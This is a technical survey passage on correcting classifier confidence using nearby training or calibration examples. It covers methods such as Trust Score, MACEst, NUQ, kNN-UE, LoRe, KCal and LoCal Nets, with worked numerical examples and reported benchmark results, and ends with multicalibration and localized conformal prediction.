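A single correction for all classes benefited much more from density. For the laser-based detector on corrupted data, adding density lowered the error of isotonic regression from 15.69% to 9.97%. But fitting isotonic regression separately for each class, without density, gave 7.08%. Density may therefore have helped the single correction partly by providing information about the class.

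### Which corrections can change the prediction or raise the confidence

All of these methods can raise confidence as well as lower it, which matters because classifiers are sometimes too cautious in dense regions. They differ in whether they can change the predicted class and in what happens at extreme distances:

| Method | Can the predicted class change? | When does confidence rise? | Very far from the data |
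|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | No | S(x) is below 1 | S(x) reaches a ceiling if features have length 1 |
| ProCal, density ratio | No | Accuracy at this confidence and proximity is higher than the confidence | Depends on the most isolated calibration examples |
| ProCal, Bin-Mean-Shift | No | Accuracy in the bin is higher than the average confidence | Same shift as the sparsest bin |
| AAR | Yes | φ(a) is large or the class term favours the prediction | φ(a) can grow or become negative |
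| Query2Uncertainty, one temperature for all classes | No | T(x) is below 1 | Temperature changes by at most 20% |

The entries for DAC and ProCal describe each method used alone. A post-hoc method applied after DAC, such as ordinary isotonic regression, may still change the predicted class. Query2Uncertainty can also change the predicted class if each class has its own correction.

Because DAC always leaves the predicted class with the highest probability, it can't lower that class's confidence below 1/K with K classes, however large S(x) becomes. For two classes, the minimum is 50%. Suppose a classifier is right only 30% of the time on a rare type of scan that it labels "benign". DAC can lower its confidence to 50% at best. ProCal can lower it to the correct 30%, but that means a 70% chance of "malignant". ProCal doesn't change the label, so anyone acting on the corrected probability should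 choose "malignant" instead.

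## Confidence from the labels of the nearest training examples

Suppose a classifier labels a scan "benign" with a confidence of 0.95. Fifty training scans lie very close to it in feature space, and 40 of them are malignant. Density-Aware Calibration (DAC) uses only the distances to these neighbours, which are small, so it would leave the confidence high. But the neighbours' labels suggest that the prediction is wrong.

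### What a count of neighbours is worth

The simplest way to use the labels is to take all reference examples within a fixed radius of the input and count how many have the predicted label. A share based on ten examples is less reliable than one based on a hundred, and the Beta distribution measures the difference. We start from a uniform prior, which treats every true share between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If s of n neighbours agree with the prediction, the updated distribution has

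mean = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (n + 3)

If 9 of 10 neighbours agree, the mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.10. If 90 of 100 agree, they are 0.89 and 0.03. If the radius contains no examples at all, they are 0.50 and 0.29. The mean can serve as the confidence, and the standard deviation shows how far more examples might still move it, so it measures epistemic uncertainty. (A prior mean of 0.5 suits two classes. With a thousand classes, it would be far too generous to a prediction with no neighbours.)

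A fixed radius is hard to use in feature space. With hundreds of features, a slightly longer radius can enclose many times more examples, so with almost any radius some inputs have no neighbours and others have thousands. Most methods therefore use the k nearest examples, however far away they are.

But with a fixed k, the Beta estimate doesn't reflect how many training examples are close to the input. With k = 10, an input with 100 close neighbours and an input with only 10 can both have 9 agreeing neighbours out of 10, which gives both a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.10. An input whose ten nearest neighbours are fifty times further away can get the same values. Denœux (1995), in *A k-Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory*, called this the main drawback of voting among neighbours. An earlier remedy gave closer neighbours more weight, but it scaled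 the weights from 0 to 1 for every input, so the nearest example got full weight even if it was very unlike the input.

### Denœux's rule: neighbours as weak evidence

Denœux's own solution lets part of the evidence support no class in particular. A neighbour at distance d contributes

support for its own class = α·exp(−γ·d²)

support for "any class" = 1 − α·exp(−γ·d²)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and γ sets how fast the support fades. Denœux's software package uses α = 0.95 by default. With γ = 1, a cat at distance 0.5 gives 0.74 to "cat" and 0.26 to "any class", and a dog at distance 1 gives 0.35 to "dog" and 0.65 to "any class".

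Dempster's rule then combines the neighbours by multiplying their supports. "Cat" with "any class" gives 0.48 for "cat", "any class" with "dog" gives 0.09 for "dog", and "any class" with itself gives 0.17. "Cat" with "dog" (0.26) is contradictory, so the rule drops it and rescales the rest to sum to one. The result is 0.65 for "cat", 0.12 for "dog" and 0.23 for "any class". Splitting the "any class" support equally between the two classes gives a probability of 0.76 for "cat".

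If both neighbours are three times as far away, "any class" gets 0.90 and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.55. Far from all the data, that probability approaches 1/K for K classes. The large share for "any class" shows that confidence is low because nearby data is missing, not because the classes overlap.

The output has the form of a probability, but nothing in the rule makes it calibrated. It helps to fit one γ per class by minimising the squared difference between these probabilities and the true labels, as in *A New Evidential K-Nearest Neighbor Rule based on Contextual Discounting* (Denœux, Kanjanatarakul and Sriboonchitta, 2019). The output can still be overconfident when classes overlap, because Dempster's rule treats every neighbour as separate evidence about one definite answer. For example, with 510 cats and 490 dogs, all at distance 1, and the numbers above, the right probability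 of "cat" is about 0.51, but the rule gives 0.9998. Once both classes have many neighbours, only the difference between the counts matters, so 60 cats and 40 dogs give the same result. A larger γ or a small k reduces the overconfidence.

### Trust Score: a ratio of two distances

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use the labels to compare distances. They first clean the reference set. Within each class, they compute every example's distance to its tenth nearest neighbour and remove a chosen fraction of the examples with the largest distances. The score for a new input is then

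Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

If the nearest remaining cat is 0.5 away and the nearest example of any other class is 1 away, the prediction "cat" has a Trust Score of 2. The prediction "dog" would have a score of at most 0.5.

The score only ranks predictions by confidence. It can take any value from zero upwards, and a score of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. One could turn it into a probability by fitting Platt's curve or isotonic regression to it on a calibration set.

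The ratio also discards the overall distance. An input at distance 5 from the cats and 10 from the dogs gets the same score of 2, even if the cats are all within 0.1 of each other. The score approaches 1 only when the input is so far away that every class is about equally distant.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high Trust Score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier. But the best possible classifier can also be wrong. If classes overlap so much that it is right only 60% of the time, predictions with high Trust Scores can be wrong 40% of the time.

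Trust Score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence in tests on five small tabular datasets, each with a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression. The advantage shrank as a network became more accurate. On photographs and images of digits, Trust Score did little or no better than the classifiers' confidence, and Jiang and colleagues call their CIFAR-100 finding "essentially a negative result". Computing the distances at different layers made little difference.

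These experiments are old, but they suggest that the labels of neighbours help most when the classifier is weak or the data have few dimensions. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) still compares classes, by measuring an input's similarity to several nearest neighbours from each one, but combines these similarities with the classifier's output probabilities.

### MACEst: how often the classifier was right nearby

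*MACEst* (Green, Rowe and Polleri, 2021) bases confidence on whether the classifier was right about the neighbours, rather than on whether they have the predicted label. The method needs four separate datasets: one to train the classifier, one to serve as the reference set, one to fit the method's two weights and one for testing. The reference set is kept separate from the training set because the classifier would look too accurate on examples it was trained on.

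For the k nearest reference examples, at distances d_1 to d_k in increasing order, MACEst computes

error term = sum of 1/d_i over the neighbours that the classifier got wrong

distance term = d_1/1 + d_2/2 + … + d_k/k

uncertainty = a × error term + b × distance term

The printed formula for the error term counts the neighbours that the classifier got right, but the text makes clear that it should count those it got wrong. Suppose three neighbours lie at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2, and the classifier got the second one wrong. The error term is 1 and the distance term is 1.67. If all the distances were ten times as long, the error term would fall to 0.1 and the distance term would rise to 16.7, so the distance term would dominate.

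MACEst does this for each class, divides each class's uncertainty by the average over classes, and applies the softmax to the negatives. Green and colleagues choose a and b to minimise ECE, so the output is meant to be a probability. (As printed, the last step couldn't give a confidence above 0.25 with ten classes and positive weights, so the software presumably also rescales the scores.)

Dividing by the average also removes the overall scale of the distance term, as the ratio does in Trust Score. Confidence therefore falls for inputs far from the training data mainly because all classes are about equally far away.

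Green and colleagues trained a random forest on handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 images of random pixels. After Platt scaling, temperature scaling or isotonic regression, most confidences were still above 0.5 and about 30% were above 0.8. MACEst often gave about 0.1, which is appropriate for a guess among ten digits. In a more realistic test, they added increasing noise to the features of the test data until accuracy fell to about 10%. The average confidence of the three rescaling methods stopped falling at about 50%, while MACEst's kept falling with accuracy.

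On familiar data the results were mixed. Some of the errors, where the NLL scores only whether the prediction was right:

| Data | MACEst, ECE in percent | Best rescaling method, ECE in percent | MACEst, NLL | Best rescaling method, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Brain recordings (EEG) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Adult census data | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
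| Text sentiment | 13.7 | 10.4 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

MACEst's lower NLL on the digits is surprising because rescaling methods should do well on familiar data. One possible explanation is that nearest-neighbour classification works well on digits, perhaps better than this random forest, so MACEst has information that the forest's scores lack. If so, MACEst would have less to add to a stronger classifier. Green and colleagues attribute the weak results on text to their simple measure of document similarity. As a rough rule, they needed several thousand examples to fill all four sets.

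### NUQ: a weighted vote with an error bar

In 2022 Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, proposed NUQ, which is close in spirit to the Beta example. It estimates the probability of each class by a vote in which nearer neighbours count more:

p(c | x) = Σ K_h(x − x_i) × [x_i has label c] / Σ K_h(x − x_i)

K_h is the same kind of bump as in kernel density estimation. The uncertainty has two parts:

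aleatoric part = 1 − highest p(c | x)

epistemic part = 1.6 × τ(x), with τ(x)² = C × v(x) / (N × density at x)

Here v(x) is the largest value of p(1 − p) over the classes, N is the number of training examples and C is a constant that depends on the kernel. We can read N × density / C as an effective number of neighbours. If the predicted class gets 0.9 of the vote and the effective number is 100, τ is 0.03 and the total uncertainty is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. With an effective number of 10, τ is 0.095 and the total uncertainty is 0.25. The two values of τ almost match the standard deviations from the Beta distribution.

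The total estimates an upper bound on the probability of error. It isn't calibrated and can exceed 1 where the density is very low, so it is safer to use it only for ranking. If all the neighbours share a label, v(x) is zero, and so is NUQ's epistemic part, however far away the neighbours are. The uniform prior avoids this problem, because the Beta distribution still has a standard deviation of 0.08 when 10 out of 10 neighbours agree.

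Kotelevskii and colleagues tested NUQ mainly on detecting unfamiliar inputs and on rejecting uncertain predictions. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the epistemic part of NUQ's uncertainty estimate separated familiar images from three unfamiliar collections with AUROCs of 0.897, 0.923 and 0.968. DDU, a method that scores inputs by their density in feature space, reached 0.896, 0.921 and 0.971, so the vote did not measurably improve detection. On ImageNet, NUQ did much better than DDU (0.995 against 0.801 on one collection and 0.824 against 0.741 on the other), but Kotelevskii and colleagues attribute this advantage to the kernel density NUQ used there, which is more flexible than DDU's mixture of Gaussians.

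One of their checks helps explain why labels add so little. On CIFAR-100, the vote among neighbours picked the same class as the network for 97.5% of the test images. The logits are a simple function of the last feature vector, so close neighbours have similar logits, and a network that fits its training data well usually places examples of the same class together. A case like the scan with 40 malignant neighbours can therefore arise only if the network gets most of those 40 training examples wrong, or if the features come from elsewhere. Disagreement may still be informative, since the images on which the vote and the network disagreed had an aleatoric part at about the 95th percentile on average.

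### kNN-UE: distance and agreement in one factor

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, start from the classifier's logits, as DAC does, and multiply all of them by

W = (α/k) × Σ exp(−d_i/τ) + λ × (S/k + b)

The first term is large when the neighbours are close. In the second term, S is the number of neighbours with the predicted label. The four constants α, τ, λ and b are chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on a calibration set. The softmax of the new logits then gives a probability for each class.

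Take the logits 3, 1 and 0, with k = 10, α = 0.5, τ = 1, λ = 0.5 and b = 0.1:

| Neighbours with the predicted label | Distance of all neighbours | W | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 10 of 10 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 2 of 10 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

The two terms are added, so agreement can make up for distance. If all the neighbours agree, W never falls below 0.55, and even an infinitely distant input has a confidence of 0.66. Multiplying the terms would avoid this. As long as W is positive, the predicted class stays the same and its confidence can't fall below 1/K, as with DAC. However, the constant b may be negative, which could make W negative and reverse the order of the classes.

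Hashimoto and colleagues tested kNN-UE with DeBERTa, a language model from before the chatbot era that they trained to classify text. The first task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, with restaurant reviews as the shifted test. The second was to decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI, with SNLI as the shifted test). The third was to find names of people, places and organisations in broadcast news, with newswire and telephone conversations as shifted tests. They used the 32 nearest neighbours and averaged over five training runs. ECE in percent:

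| Test data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | DAC | kNN-UE, distance only | kNN-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.42 | 4.10 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant reviews (shifted) | 4.69 | 5.10 | 2.35 | 2.23 | 1.45 |
| MNLI | 8.36 | 2.73 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| SNLI (shifted) | 9.77 | 3.92 | 2.27 | 2.12 | 1.80 |
| Names, broadcast news | 7.79 | 5.34 | 1.62 | 3.37 | 1.78 |
| Names, newswire (shifted) | 17.05 | 12.76 | 7.91 | 8.78 | 7.50 |
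| Names, telephone (shifted) | 21.20 | 19.69 | 14.42 | 14.61 | 14.15 |

Other baselines, including label smoothing, dropout at test time and several density-based methods, nearly always had a higher ECE than kNN-UE.

Distance alone gave most of the improvement over temperature scaling. Adding the labels clearly helped on restaurant reviews and on names in broadcast news and newswire. On MNLI the result got slightly worse, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. The study didn't test labels without distance, so we don't know how much labels alone would have helped. It also didn't compare against isotonic regression, which was often much better than a single temperature on the image networks in earlier sections.

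Using the labels lowered confidence more for wrong predictions than for correct ones. On restaurant reviews, average confidence fell from 0.82 to 0.72 for wrong predictions and from 0.95 to 0.93 for correct ones. On MNLI, the labels also made confidence much better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. The ranking measure, where lower is better and zero is close to perfect, fell from 31.3 for the uncorrected model to 30.2 with distance alone and 23.8 with both distance and labels.

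### What the search costs

For the 4,908 sentence pairs in the MNLI test, the uncorrected model took 8.4 seconds and kNN-UE took 9.1, even though it searched almost 400,000 training examples. DAC took 785 seconds, because Hashimoto and colleagues searched the features of every layer. kNN-UE adds more time when the task is finding names, because every word needs its own search, and the time doubled from 2.5 to 5.0 seconds.

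Approximate search recovers most of this time:

| Search, names in broadcast news | Seconds | True nearest neighbours found | ECE in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.99 | 100% | 1.78 |
| Compressed vectors and clusters | 3.31 | 18.6% | 1.92 |
| The same, with fewer dimensions | 2.87 | 0.02% | 2.14 |

In the last row, the search found practically none of the true nearest neighbours, yet the ECE stayed far below the uncorrected 7.79%. The largest error in any confidence bin did increase, from 26% to 34%, but this figure varies a lot between runs. For average calibration, kNN-UE seems mostly to need neighbours from roughly the same part of the feature space as the word, and the exact neighbours seem to matter much less than the method's design suggests.

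### Wrong labels

If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, then in a region where the prediction is right 95% of the time, only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the neighbours will agree with it. Using more neighbours makes the Beta distribution narrower around this wrong value. With a clean calibration set, kNN-UE could compensate by learning larger values of λ or b. If the calibration labels contain the same errors, 86% will look correct during fitting and on a test set from the same source.

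Labelling errors concentrated in one region are harder to correct, since the fitted constants are the same everywhere. If one hospital has labelled a particular kind of malignant scan as benign, the classifier will learn to repeat the mistake, and the neighbours' labels will match its predictions. Distance, label agreement and MACEst's record of past errors would then all support high confidence in a wrong answer.

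Trust Score's filter partly protects against isolated labelling errors. A cat labelled "dog" probably lies far from the real dogs, so the filter would remove it among the first examples. The filter would keep ten such cats if they were close together. Jiang and colleagues' software can instead remove examples whose neighbours mostly have other labels, but they did not test this option. They did not filter the larger image datasets.

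Denœux's rule can use recorded doubts about a label, though most datasets don't include them. When an expert is only 70% sure that a training scan is malignant, the rule assigns 70% of the scan's usual support to "malignant" and the rest to "any class". Denœux and colleagues report that their 2019 version outperformed alternatives when labels were uncertain in this way.

### Rare classes

If a disease has only 30 training examples and k = 50, at most 60% of a case's nearest neighbours can have the correct diagnosis, however typical the case is. Methods that search for neighbours within each class separately, such as Trust Score, avoid this limit.

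Rarity still affects Trust Score, because the nearest member of a small class tends to be further away. In a space with m effective dimensions, a class with 100 times fewer examples has its nearest member about 100^(1/m) times as far away, which is 10 times for m = 2 and 1.6 times for m = 10. Trust Score is lower by the same factor for correct predictions of the rare class.

A vote among neighbours, as in NUQ, reflects how common each class is in the reference set. This is correct if each class is as common in use as it is in the reference set. But suppose 10% of the reference scans are malignant, while 50% of the scans at a specialist clinic are. Where the two classes overlap completely, the vote gives "malignant" a probability of 10%, but the correct probability at the clinic is 50%.

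The name-finding task has 37 labels, and most words are labelled "not a name". On this task, adding neighbour labels to kNN-UE made confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones in all three tests. The ranking measure, where lower is better, rose from 17.6 to 20.1 on broadcast news and from 65.4 to 71.8 on telephone conversations, for example. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that correct predictions of rare labels often have neighbours with other labels, so their confidence falls too far. Average calibration can improve even when this makes the ranking worse. In a constructed example with six predictions, they lowered the confidence of one correct prediction from 0.50 to 0.45, just below that of three wrong ones. ECE improved slightly, from 17.7% to 16.8%, while the ranking measure worsened from 19 to 122.

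## Correcting confidence region by region

Two regions can be equally sparse and still need opposite corrections. In an example from Barbera and colleagues, a classifier gives a class a probability of 0.6 in two equally dense regions. The class makes up 55% of the examples in one region and 65% in the other. ProCal sorts inputs by confidence and density, so it would pool the two regions and leave the 0.6 roughly as it is. To correct both, a method has to use the input's location in feature space, for example by checking how often the classifier was right on held-out examples nearby.

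### A weighted average of nearby outcomes

Luo and colleagues, who introduced the local calibration error (LCE), also proposed a correction called local recalibration, or LoRe. It replaces the confidence of an input x with

new confidence = Σ k(x, x_i) × correct_i / Σ k(x, x_i)

The weights k and the outcomes correct_i (1 for right, 0 for wrong) are the same as in LCE, and the sums run over the held-out examples in the same confidence bin as x.

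Suppose a new scan has a confidence of 0.85 and its bin contains five held-out scans. With weights of exp(−distance / bandwidth), three different bandwidths give these results:

| Distance | Prediction | Weight, bandwidth 0.02 | Weight, bandwidth 0.4 | Weight, bandwidth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | wrong | 0.007 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | right | 0.00005 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | wrong | almost 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
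| 0.8 | right | almost 0 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 1.6 | right | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| New confidence | | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With the widest bandwidth, all five scans count almost equally, so the result is the share of correct predictions in the bin. Every input in the bin gets this value, which makes LoRe identical to histogram binning. With the narrowest bandwidth, the result is the outcome for the nearest scan, so it is always close to 0 or 1.

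The estimate from the middle bandwidth is still very noisy here. If the classifier had been right about the nearest scan, the new confidence would be 0.81 instead of 0.40. The five weighted examples are as informative as about three equally weighted ones, so the standard error is roughly 0.27. Where accuracy is 80%, LoRe would need the equivalent of 64 equally weighted neighbours in the same confidence bin to reduce the standard error to 0.05, and sparse regions rarely have that many.

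LoRe also doesn't lower confidence just because an input is isolated. If all five scans were 10 units further away, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the new confidence would still be 0.40. With a Gaussian kernel of the same bandwidth, almost all the weight would go to the nearest scan, and the result would be close to 0.

### How well local recalibration works

Luo and colleagues tested whether LoRe helps groups of people that it knows nothing about. They measured the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin of any group:

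| Task and groups | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | One temperature per group | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of communities, by largest ethnic group | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Hair colour in photographs, by hair type | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

LoRe did better than using a separate temperature for each group, even though it had no group labels. This is good evidence for the method because the groups are independent of LoRe's kernel. But the remaining errors are hard to interpret. The crime task had only 500 test communities, and the largest of many gaps will be big by chance if some bins hold few examples.

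LoRe's effect on average calibration varied. On ImageNet, it lowered ECE from 3.7% to 0.7%. Isotonic regression had a higher ECE (1.1%) but a better NLL (0.945 against 0.955). On the hair-colour task, LoRe raised ECE from 1.8% to 2.8%.

They also simulated a system that can ask a person for help. If the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the penalty for asking, the system should ask whenever its confidence is below 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. On ImageNet, LoRe gave the best total result over a wide range of penalty ratios.

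Luo and colleagues computed the ImageNet distances using a second network, Inception-v3, whose 2,048 features they compressed to 50 or fewer. One of their two compression methods, t-SNE, arranges a fixed set of points and has no formula for placing a new one, so it is awkward to use with a classifier that regularly receives new inputs. The other method, principal component analysis, can place new points.

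### DBCal: neighbours among the scores

*DBCal* (Hagen, Pazdernik and colleagues, 2022) also compares an input with similar held-out examples, but measures similarity by the classifier's output scores. It applies Bayes' rule as ProCal does, using the scores y instead of confidence and proximity. P(correct | y) is the overall accuracy times the density of correct predictions at y, divided by the density of all predictions at y.

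The printed formula leaves out the overall accuracy, which the ratio needs if each density integrates to one. For example, if a classifier is right 80% of the time and the two densities are 3 and 2.8, the probability is 0.8 × 3 / 2.8 = 0.86. Without the accuracy, it would be 1.07.

"Density-based calibration" only rescales scores, like temperature scaling but more flexibly. Despite its name, it does not account for how dense the training data are around an input.

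DBCal worked well in two small tests. For a network that separated two overlapping bell curves, ECE stayed below 0.2%, even before the network had learned anything. For a network that labelled each pixel of microscope images with one of five classes, ECE was just over 2%. The second test used only eight images, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so the result is weaker evidence than the same number of independent pixels would give. Hagen and colleagues didn't compare DBCal with temperature scaling or isotonic regression.

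### KCal: replacing the last layer

LoRe corrects only the confidence in the predicted class. In *Taking a Step Back with KCal*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022) estimate the probabilities of all classes. They discard the network's last layer and average the labels of the calibration examples, giving nearer examples more weight, as in NUQ. KCal mainly adds a small network that compresses the features to at most 32 numbers (128 for ImageNet). They train this network on the original training data so that the weighted average predicts the labels well, then choose the bandwidth on the calibration set. For CIFAR-100, KCal must store 5,000 examples of 32 numbers each, which is equal to 0.2% of the classifier's parameter count.

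They prove that the vote approaches the true class probabilities, given the compressed features, as the calibration set grows. This requires the bandwidth to shrink, but slowly enough that the number of examples within it keeps growing. When the bandwidth shrinks at the best rate, the mean squared error of each class's estimated density falls in proportion to m^(−4/(d+4)), where m is the number of examples of that class and d is the number of compressed features. With d = 32, the exponent is −1/9, so halving the error takes 512 times as many examples.

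Their bound on the calibration error also assumes that every class's density stays above some positive minimum, which rules out nearly empty regions. KCal can be badly overconfident in such regions. With a Gaussian kernel, it gives an input far from all the calibration data a probability close to 1 for the class of its nearest neighbour.

Lin and colleagues compared ten options, including no correction, on image and medical data. KCal had the best average rank on the Brier score and on class-wise ECE, which measures calibration error for each class separately, but it ranked fourth on ordinary ECE.

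Part of KCal's improvement on medical data depends on having calibration data from the same patients. In one test, the classifier sorted brain recordings into six patterns, including seizures. When the calibration and test sets shared patients, KCal lowered class-wise ECE from 8.0% to 2.0% and raised accuracy from 59% to 66%. With different patients in the two sets, class-wise ECE fell only from 8.1% to 4.7%, and accuracy rose from 59% to 62%. Dirichlet calibration, which is related to matrix scaling and doesn't use neighbours, had a similar gap, with a class-wise ECE of 2.2% for shared patients and 5.1% for different ones, so flexible methods in general probably have this problem.

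### LoCal Nets: learning from the neighbours' frequencies

Barbera and colleagues presented LoCal Nets at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. A LoCal Net is a small network that takes a trained classifier's features and produces two things: new logits, and a new feature vector of 50 numbers. During training, a kernel vote in the new feature space estimates how common each class is around each example. The loss is

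JS distance between predicted probabilities and neighbours' class frequencies + λ × NLL of those frequencies

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) distance compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, by way of their average M:

JS distance = √(½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M))

Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the weighted frequencies among the neighbours are 0.6 and 0.4. The distance between the two distributions is 0.25. Lowering "cat" to 0.7 reduces the distance to 0.07, so training pulls the prediction towards the local frequencies. The distance can't exceed 0.83, so one extreme disagreement has a limited effect.

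The first term alone would allow a useless solution. The network could move all examples to the same point, where the neighbours' frequencies are just the overall class frequencies, and predict those for every input. The second term prevents this by rewarding a feature space in which the neighbours' frequencies predict the true label.

Once trained, a LoCal Net needs no stored examples or search. But it cannot directly detect when an input has no neighbours, and its confidence on such inputs depends on how the small network extrapolates.

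### From local to strong calibration

Strong calibration concerns the whole list of class probabilities. Among all inputs that get 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, those classes must occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Barbera and colleagues prove that local calibration leads to strong calibration in the limit. The proof rests on the inequality

|true − predicted| ≤ |true − neighbours' frequency| + |neighbours' frequency − predicted|

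A model is locally calibrated with tolerance ε if, at every input, its predictions are within ε of the neighbours' frequencies. Local calibration therefore bounds the last term. The middle term goes to zero as the amount of data grows, so the average error is at most ε in the limit.

The middle term vanishes only if the examples are independent draws from one distribution over a bounded region, and the density and class probabilities are continuous. The bandwidth γ must also shrink to zero while n·γ^d grows without limit, where n is the number of examples and d the number of features. To keep n·γ^d the same when the bandwidth is halved, a dataset with 50 features needs 2^50, or about 10^15, times as many examples. The experiments used a fixed bandwidth of 10 because training collapsed when it was too small. The theorem therefore gives a reason for the training objective but no guarantee for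 the networks that Barbera and colleagues tested.

Some of their results, in percent and averaged over five runs, where MLCE is the largest local error of any input:

| Data | Method | LCE | MLCE | ECE, averaged over classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uncorrected | 1.54 | 87.4 | 1.53 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 1.27 | 82.0 | 0.72 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet calibration | 0.99 | 81.3 | 0.37 | 89.0 |
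| CIFAR-10 | KCal | 0.95 | 79.2 | 0.54 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LoCal Nets | 0.79 | 62.8 | 0.48 | 88.8 |
| TissueMNIST medical images | Uncorrected | 7.68 | 97.0 | 7.25 | 60.3 |
| TissueMNIST medical images | Dirichlet calibration | 2.76 | 96.4 | 0.62 | 61.7 |
| TissueMNIST medical images | KCal | 1.65 | 71.8 | 1.26 | 63.2 |
| TissueMNIST medical images | LoCal Nets | 1.44 | 72.9 | 1.00 | 63.0 |

The averages in the table are 28% lower for MLCE and 49% lower for LCE than those of the uncorrected network. A figure caption in the paper gives different reductions for CIFAR-10, roughly 64% in MLCE and 36% in LCE, but doesn't specify the baseline.

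LoCal Nets had the lowest LCE on all three datasets. Their global calibration was good but not consistently the best. Dirichlet calibration had a lower ECE on CIFAR-10 and TissueMNIST, and the two methods had nearly equal ECEs on CIFAR-100 (0.18% and 0.19%). The LoCal Nets' lead in LCE may be somewhat overstated, because Barbera and colleagues measured LCE with the same bandwidth they used to train them.

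### Multicalibration: groups instead of neighbourhoods

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how to correct predictions for a chosen family of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is multicalibrated if, in every group and at every predicted probability v, the event occurs with frequency close to v. For a medical risk score, the groups might be women, people over 60, smokers and all combinations of these.

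The algorithm searches for a group and a predicted value where the average prediction differs from the average outcome by more than the tolerance. It shifts those predictions by the size of the gap and repeats the search until it finds no more such gaps. Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it, but the process still ends because every shift lowers the mean squared error. If a set with 5% of the population has a gap of 0.1, the shift lowers the error by 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. The error starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most 2,000 shifts of this size.

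The family can't include every possible group. After the fact, you can always pick out the people who repaid their loans despite a low predicted probability, and no predictor could have been calibrated for that group without knowing who would repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple enough rule can identify in advance and that make up at least a fixed share of the population. Their algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

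A named group has a fixed boundary, and its members may lie far apart in feature space, as people over 60 do, whereas a neighbourhood has a soft boundary and moves with the input, so each input has its own. Multicalibration can give guarantees from a finite sample because each group is large, but large groups are a weakness in sparse regions, where a rare kind of scan may belong only to groups that consist mostly of ordinary scans. Groups such as "over 60" are easy to define in a table of patient data, but Barbera and colleagues point out that a network's features have no such meaning and that searching them for groups is computationally intractable.

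### Sets that widen where data are sparse

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single confidence. It uses a score that is high when a label fits an input badly, such as 1 minus the label's predicted probability. Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and the sets should contain the true label 90% of the time. The threshold is then the 90th smallest of the scores given to the examples' true labels, and the set for a new input contains every label whose score doesn't exceed it. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time.

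This 90% is an average over all inputs, known as marginal coverage. If dense regions held nine tenths of the inputs, the sets could contain the true label 95% of the time there and only 45% of the time in sparse regions, and the average would still be 90%.

*Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) gives more weight to calibration examples near the new input. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (Hore and Barber, 2023) describes the threshold as a weighted quantile in which the new input also has a weight, attached to an infinite score. The kernel gives the new input a weight of 1. In the example with five scans and a bandwidth of 0.4, the neighbours' weights add up to 1.91, so the infinite score has 1 / 2.91 = 34% of the total weight. This is more than 10%, so the 90% quantile is infinite and the prediction set contains every label. The threshold becomes finite only when the neighbours'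 weights add up to at least 9. LoRe would give the same scan a confidence of 0.40 without indicating how little data that estimate was based on.

*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) introduces EPICSCORE, which widens the sets using a Bayesian model of how the scores are distributed at each input. The model is fitted to half of the calibration data. It averages over many explanations of the data, which should differ more where examples are few, spreading out the predicted scores. EPICSCORE uses the other half to set a threshold on the scores' percentiles in the predicted distributions.

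When the model predicts a number, the score can be the size of its error. Suppose the threshold is the 90th percentile of the predicted scores, which have a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 1. If the standard deviation is 1 in a dense region and 4 in a sparse one, the interval extends 2.3 to each side of the prediction in the dense region and 6.1 in the sparse one.

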